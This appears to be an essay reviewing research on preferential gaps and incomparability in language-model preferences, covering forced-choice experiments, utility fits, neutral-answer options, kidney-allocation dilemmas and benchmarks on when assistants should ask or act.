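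Mazeika and colleagues describe preferential gaps as missing links in the network of a model's preferences. A forced choice can't reveal a missing link, because the model must always answer A or B, so they measured how consistently a model favoured one outcome when they repeated or rephrased the comparison. Larger models were more consistent, which they interpret as a form of "emerging completeness". They add that this result alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or random.

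When the two orders are pooled, a model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time, so the analysis treats the outcomes as equally valuable. But a model with a preferential gap might also fall back on the first option. If it instead settled the gap by always picking the same outcome, like Petersen's mule walking to the hay every time, it would look fully decisive. Models can therefore become more decisive without having fewer gaps.

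In the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, was below 1%. A model that picked at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples of options, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so the large models' choices were far from random.

This result limits how common one kind of gap can be. Suppose a model always picks the better-paid law job over the original, but has a 50% chance of picking music over either law job. Its choices form a cycle when it picks the original law job over music and music over the better-paid one, which happens 25% of the time. If fewer than 1% of triples produce cycles, fewer than 4% can be of this kind. The limit doesn't apply to gaps that a model settles the same way every time. The sample also includes few good tests for a gap, because a random triple drawn from 500 mostly unrelated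 outcomes will seldom contain two versions of the same thing.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility model to the choices, and it predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The model gives each outcome a value that varies from one choice to the next, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

A good fit to this formula doesn't rule out gaps either. Suppose the original law job has an average of 0 and the better-paid one has an average of 2.33, both with a standard deviation of 1, while music has an average of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that the better-paid law job beats the original 95% of the time but beats music only 55% of the time, and that music beats the original 55% of the time. This is nearly the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model could not fit. A researcher who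 looked only at the averages would see a complete ranking and miss the gap, because its only sign is music's large standard deviation.

### Improving an option in steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to the small-improvement test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and a second model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then had models choose between each step and the same 30 comparison statements, running 20 trials per pair, half in each order.

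If a model has coherent values, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over a fixed alternative statement. The table shows how often this held across all seven steps for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, but the test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a score of 58.6% would mean that about 91% of steps had no dip. The models' responses therefore usually moved in the right direction or stayed the same.

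The score doesn't show how many of the failures involve gaps, and the same gap could count as coherent or incoherent depending on how the model settled it. If a person has a gap between two options, improving one can't make them like it less but may still leave them without a preference, so their choices should stay flat over part of the ladder. A model that always picked the first option in such cases would choose each outcome exactly half the time and pass, but if it picked based on incidental wording, its choices would go up and down from step to step and it would fail.

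The data could be more informative than the score, because a researcher could search them for ladders on which a model reliably prefers each step to the one below but chooses every step about half the time against some statement outside the ladder. A preferential gap would produce this pattern in forced choices, and a long run of steps chosen about half the time would indicate a wide gap.

Reasoning raised the score at every model size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The gain from reasoning gives some support to the view, raised in the debate over Thornley's post, that a system that reasons longer will have fewer gaps. But reasoning could also have reduced careless mistakes in comparisons the models could already make.

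### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain models' inconsistent choices. If it could, the choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be how often the model picks *x* over *y*. If *p*(*x*, *y*) and *p*(*y*, *z*) are both at least one half, then

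*p*(*x*, *z*) ≥ max( *p*(*x*, *y*), *p*(*y*, *z*) )

A preferential gap can break this rule. If a model always picks the better-paid law job over the original, and picks the original over music half the time, the rule requires it to always pick the better-paid job over music. A model with a gap might still pick the better-paid job only half the time, 50 percentage points less often than the rule requires.

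The researchers tested seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The models made forced choices between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

The researchers presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every combination of model and task, the rule failed more often than a single noisy ranking could explain, and the inconsistency remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, the open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

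Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and picks one at random for each choice. If one ranking placed both law jobs above music, another placed both below, and the model used each half the time, it would choose like the divided crowd of writers described earlier. They suggest that the rankings come from a similar crowd, since models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values and then from many raters.

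This explanation often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers also estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 when two rankings are equally common and closer to 1 when one is much more common.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
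| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

People's answers to the sacrifice question gave 2.57, though that figure pools many different people.

The results on factual tasks are a reason not to treat these rankings as competing values. OLMo 3 7B scored 4.86 on city populations, where every comparison has a correct answer. It may have used several rules of thumb, such as how famous a city is or how often its name appears in text. If partial knowledge can produce several rankings of cities, something similar could produce several rankings of jokes or victims. The estimates near five are also rough, because the method became less reliable on simulated data with five rankings.

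The study doesn't directly rule out Mazeika and colleagues' utility model either. The transitivity rule holds if the noise has the same distribution for every option, but their model allows a different standard deviation for each outcome, so it can break the rule. Chawla and colleagues compared their explanation only with a single Bradley-Terry ranking, which is easier to outperform.

Their method does allow for indecision. They note that models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random, so they include a probability α of a random pick. If α is 0.4, a model that would otherwise choose one option 95% of the time chooses it 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77% of the time. However, α is the same for every pair under a given ranking, so it can't show which particular pairs a preferential gap affects.

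### Offering a neutral answer

Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had the same model compare lives from every pair of the 11 countries in that analysis, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, a hierarchy of countries appeared again.

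GPT-4o may have a slight bias that shows only when it has to pick. Its "No preference" could also mean that it values the lives equally, has a preferential gap, or learned in training not to rank nationalities. A researcher could test these explanations by keeping the neutral option and varying the number of lives. A model that values lives equally should save eleven people from one country over ten from another. A model with a gap might stay neutral in that case but save a thousand people over one. A model that stayed neutral even then would probably be following a rule against comparing countries.

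Khan and colleagues also found that models' answers to survey questions changed when the answer options were reversed or when the model was asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The changes were often larger than the standard deviation of countries' average answers. Neutral answers are affected too, so tests should vary the option order and response format before counting them.

*Mind the Gap* tested how 24 models rank 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness against privacy. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

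Neutral answers to such questions do not necessarily show widespread indecision, because even someone who could rank every concrete outcome should often give them. A person might tell a small lie to protect a friend's medical records but refuse to lie under oath to protect a friend's shopping list. "Depends" is then the right answer to the abstract question, and it does not imply that the person is unable to rank the options in any particular case.

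Concrete dilemmas are better evidence because they supply the details, and the models differed widely on them. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually picked a side, while versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, so differences this large are more likely to come from later training, or from how each model handles the format, than from the indecision of human writers.

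Neutral answers also help to identify which of a model's stated preferences predict its choices. When models had to pick a side on every question, their ranking of values in the abstract questions often predicted little about their choices in the dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions improved the match, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that some of the forced answers were close to arbitrary, and that the sides models still took when they could answer neutrally reflected real tendencies.

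When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They attribute the drop to having few firm choices left to rank. The low correlation does not show that the models' values had no influence on what they did.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some of the best comparisons with people come from hypothetical decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models 14 choices that people had already faced. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. In a second version, the chooser could toss a coin instead.

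People tossed the coin much more often than any of the models. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku tossed it most often. When the coin was replaced with other ways to avoid choosing, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", the models still rarely used them.

The models also answered more uniformly than people did when they had to pick a patient. About 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient in a pair, versus 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. But this compares disagreement among many people with repeated answers from one model, so it doesn't show that individual people were less sure.

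The human coin tosses are an imperfect measure of incomparability. In nine of the 14 choices, the patients differed in only one respect, so there was nothing to trade off, yet people tossed the coin at roughly similar rates across the choices. Someone who thinks that drinking shouldn't affect who gets a kidney might toss a coin because it is fair, without feeling torn.

#### Teaching models to toss the coin

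Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models to imitate people's decisions. For each of 132 people, they used the first 30 of 40 decisions for training and the last ten for testing. The models never chose the coin before this training, but they chose it in a substantial share of cases afterwards, so the 3,960 training examples were enough to teach them the behaviour.

However, the models didn't learn when to toss a coin. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

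Suppose people toss the coin in 35% of cases and a model in 20%, with no connection between the two. Then the person will have decided in 65% of the cases where the model tosses, and the model will miss 80% of the person's tosses. These rates are invented, but they show that a model could produce the reported results if it had learned roughly how often to toss a coin and almost nothing about when.

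Part of the failure may be unavoidable, because the prompt described the patients but apparently not the person whose decision the model had to predict. If one person is torn over a case and another is not, no model can get both right from the same description. A fairer test would compare the share of people who toss the coin in each case with the model's probability of doing so. If the two were correlated across cases, the model would have learned which cases people find hard.

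#### A preference for the lottery

Fourteen months later, three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), reported almost the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. The chooser could give a kidney to either of two patients or decide randomly. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs but had since stopped.

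About 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, and roughly a third chose to decide randomly. Most models decided randomly almost every time. Models with reasoning chose Patient A in 9.4% of cases, and those without it in 24.7%. The result didn't depend on whether the random option was worded as "decide randomly", "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance".

Hosseini and colleagues trace this apparent indecision to a view about fairness. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour, models averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. When models with reasoning judged Patient B highly responsible but still decided randomly, they usually acknowledged that responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

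A model that reasons this way may have a complete ranking with the lottery at the top. On the three menus described earlier, it would choose the lottery whenever it was offered and the patients had equal medical need. A researcher could apply the small-improvement test by slightly improving one patient's medical prospects. If the model chose the lottery only because the patients had equal claims, it should then stop choosing it.

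The experiment contains a rough version of this test, although it varied blame instead of medical benefit. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known the risks, and 12.6% of the time when Patient B had no access to that information. The strength of the reason affected these models' choices, so they weren't following a rule to randomise in every case.

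Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2025 result to differences between the scenarios. Their two patients were identical except for behaviour that the models did not count against either of them, while the earlier patients differed in ways that the models used, such as age. That is plausible, but many of the models were also newer. Running the same models on both sets of patients would show how much of the change is due to the scenario.

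### Silent rankings of someone else's options

An assistant often has to choose for a person whose preferences it knows only in part. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models detect when the preferences they are given don't settle a question. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model GPT-OSS 120B.

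Suppose someone ranks four job perks in this order: a raise, extra holiday, a shorter commute and a new desk. We can't tell from the ranking whether they would prefer a raise and a desk or extra holiday and a shorter commute. If the perks are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 to them, the first bundle is worth 11 and the second 17. If they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first is still worth 11 but the second only 5.

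One bundle clearly beats another only if we can match each item in the worse bundle with a different item in the better one that the person likes at least as much. Neither bundle of perks passes this test, so the correct answer is that we can't tell.

All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Only a few answers mentioned that this was an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues marked those answers wrong too, but counting them as correct made almost no difference to the results.

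The models made different mistakes when the input was a list of comparisons between single items. If someone prefers a raise to extra holiday, and extra holiday to a shorter commute, we can infer from this chain that they prefer the raise to the shorter commute. If no chain links two items in either direction, they are incomparable on the information given. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer where no chain existed, for example by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B tended to stop searching too early and declare items incomparable when a chain did exist.

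GPT-5.2 therefore ranked bundles it had no basis for ranking, but failed to rank items it could have ranked. It had no general tendency to be decisive or indecisive. Testing it only on bundles would suggest that it ignores incomparability, while testing it only on chains might suggest that it treats all options as incomparable.

### Asking when it could act

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found mostly the second kind of mistake. Each task was a practical decision, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. The model could act, ask about a preference, ask what the decision should aim for, or propose relaxing a requirement that made the task impossible.

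Missing information doesn't always matter to a decision. Imagine that a user likes apartment X best but hasn't said how they rank Y and Z. If X is available, the assistant should book it. If only Y and Z are available, it should ask. The benchmark's preference tasks work in this way, with one comparison hidden, so that two complete rankings *p*₁ and *p*₂ fit what the model knows. If Γ(*p*) is the set of acceptable actions under ranking *p*, the model should act when

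Γ(*p*₁) ∩ Γ(*p*₂) ≠ ∅

In other words, it should act if at least one action is acceptable under both rankings.

The benchmark has 4,320 tasks in matched pairs. In each pair, the right decision is to act in one task and to ask or relax a requirement in the other. GPT-6 Astra made 321 wrong decisions, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on the rest. Most of Claude 5 Sonnet's errors, 468 of 551, were also on tasks where it should have acted.

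Only some of these errors were needless questions about preferences. The tasks were split equally among preferences, the aim of the decision, and impossible requirements. GPT-6 Astra did better on the preference tasks than on the other two kinds, so preference tasks account for fewer than a third of the pairs in which it got at least one decision wrong.

The errors also depended heavily on the instructions. On a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues compared their original prompts with versions that specified what each kind of response had to contain. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of pairs with the original prompts and 98.33% with the explicit ones. All of its responses were readable under both, so the explicit prompts changed its decisions, not just their formatting. Perhaps having to supply a specific action or question led it to check whether a question was necessary.

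### Unstated preferences and absent ones

In the bundle study, models answered when they should have said that they couldn't tell, while Li and colleagues found that models chose alternatives to acting when they should have acted. The response format explains part of this difference. In the main bundle test, models answered freely, without being told that a question might have no answer. Li and colleagues' prompts named three alternatives to acting, which may have made them seem more appropriate.

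Comparing formats within the same study supports this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues found that models recognised open questions more often, at least in some tasks, when the prompt ended with "if known". The largest gains came when a list of answers included "there is not enough information to decide". But on the chains of comparisons, that list also led Claude to choose this option for questions that had a definite answer. Some of the remaining contrast may be because the two studies tested different models.

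The tasks also require different judgments. In the bundle study, the question is about the missing comparison, so a model can't answer without it. In the apartment example, the missing comparison between Y and Z may be irrelevant. A model could easily make both errors by overlooking missing information when the prompt doesn't draw attention to it and overestimating its importance when the prompt does.

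Neither study tests what a model does for a person who has a preferential gap. Li and colleagues hide one comparison from a complete ranking, so the user always has an answer to give. In the bundle study, "we can't tell" is correct whether the person has an unstated preference or none. If a user has no preference between Y and Z, asking won't reveal one. The assistant could instead book either one if the user just wants a home, or explain the trade-off and leave the choice to them.

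A model could get a perfect score on both benchmarks and still treat a torn user as someone who hasn't said what they want. Ren and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this, because the models had trouble acting for a simulated user without a preference, even when the prompt stated that there was none. A researcher could adapt Li and colleagues' tasks by having the user say, "I know everything about both apartments and I still can't rank them," then lowering the rent on Y by $10 a month and having the user say that they still can't decide. A model that then insists on Y because it is cheaper has treated the user as indifferent, and one that asks again which apartment they prefer has treated them as someone with an unstated preference.
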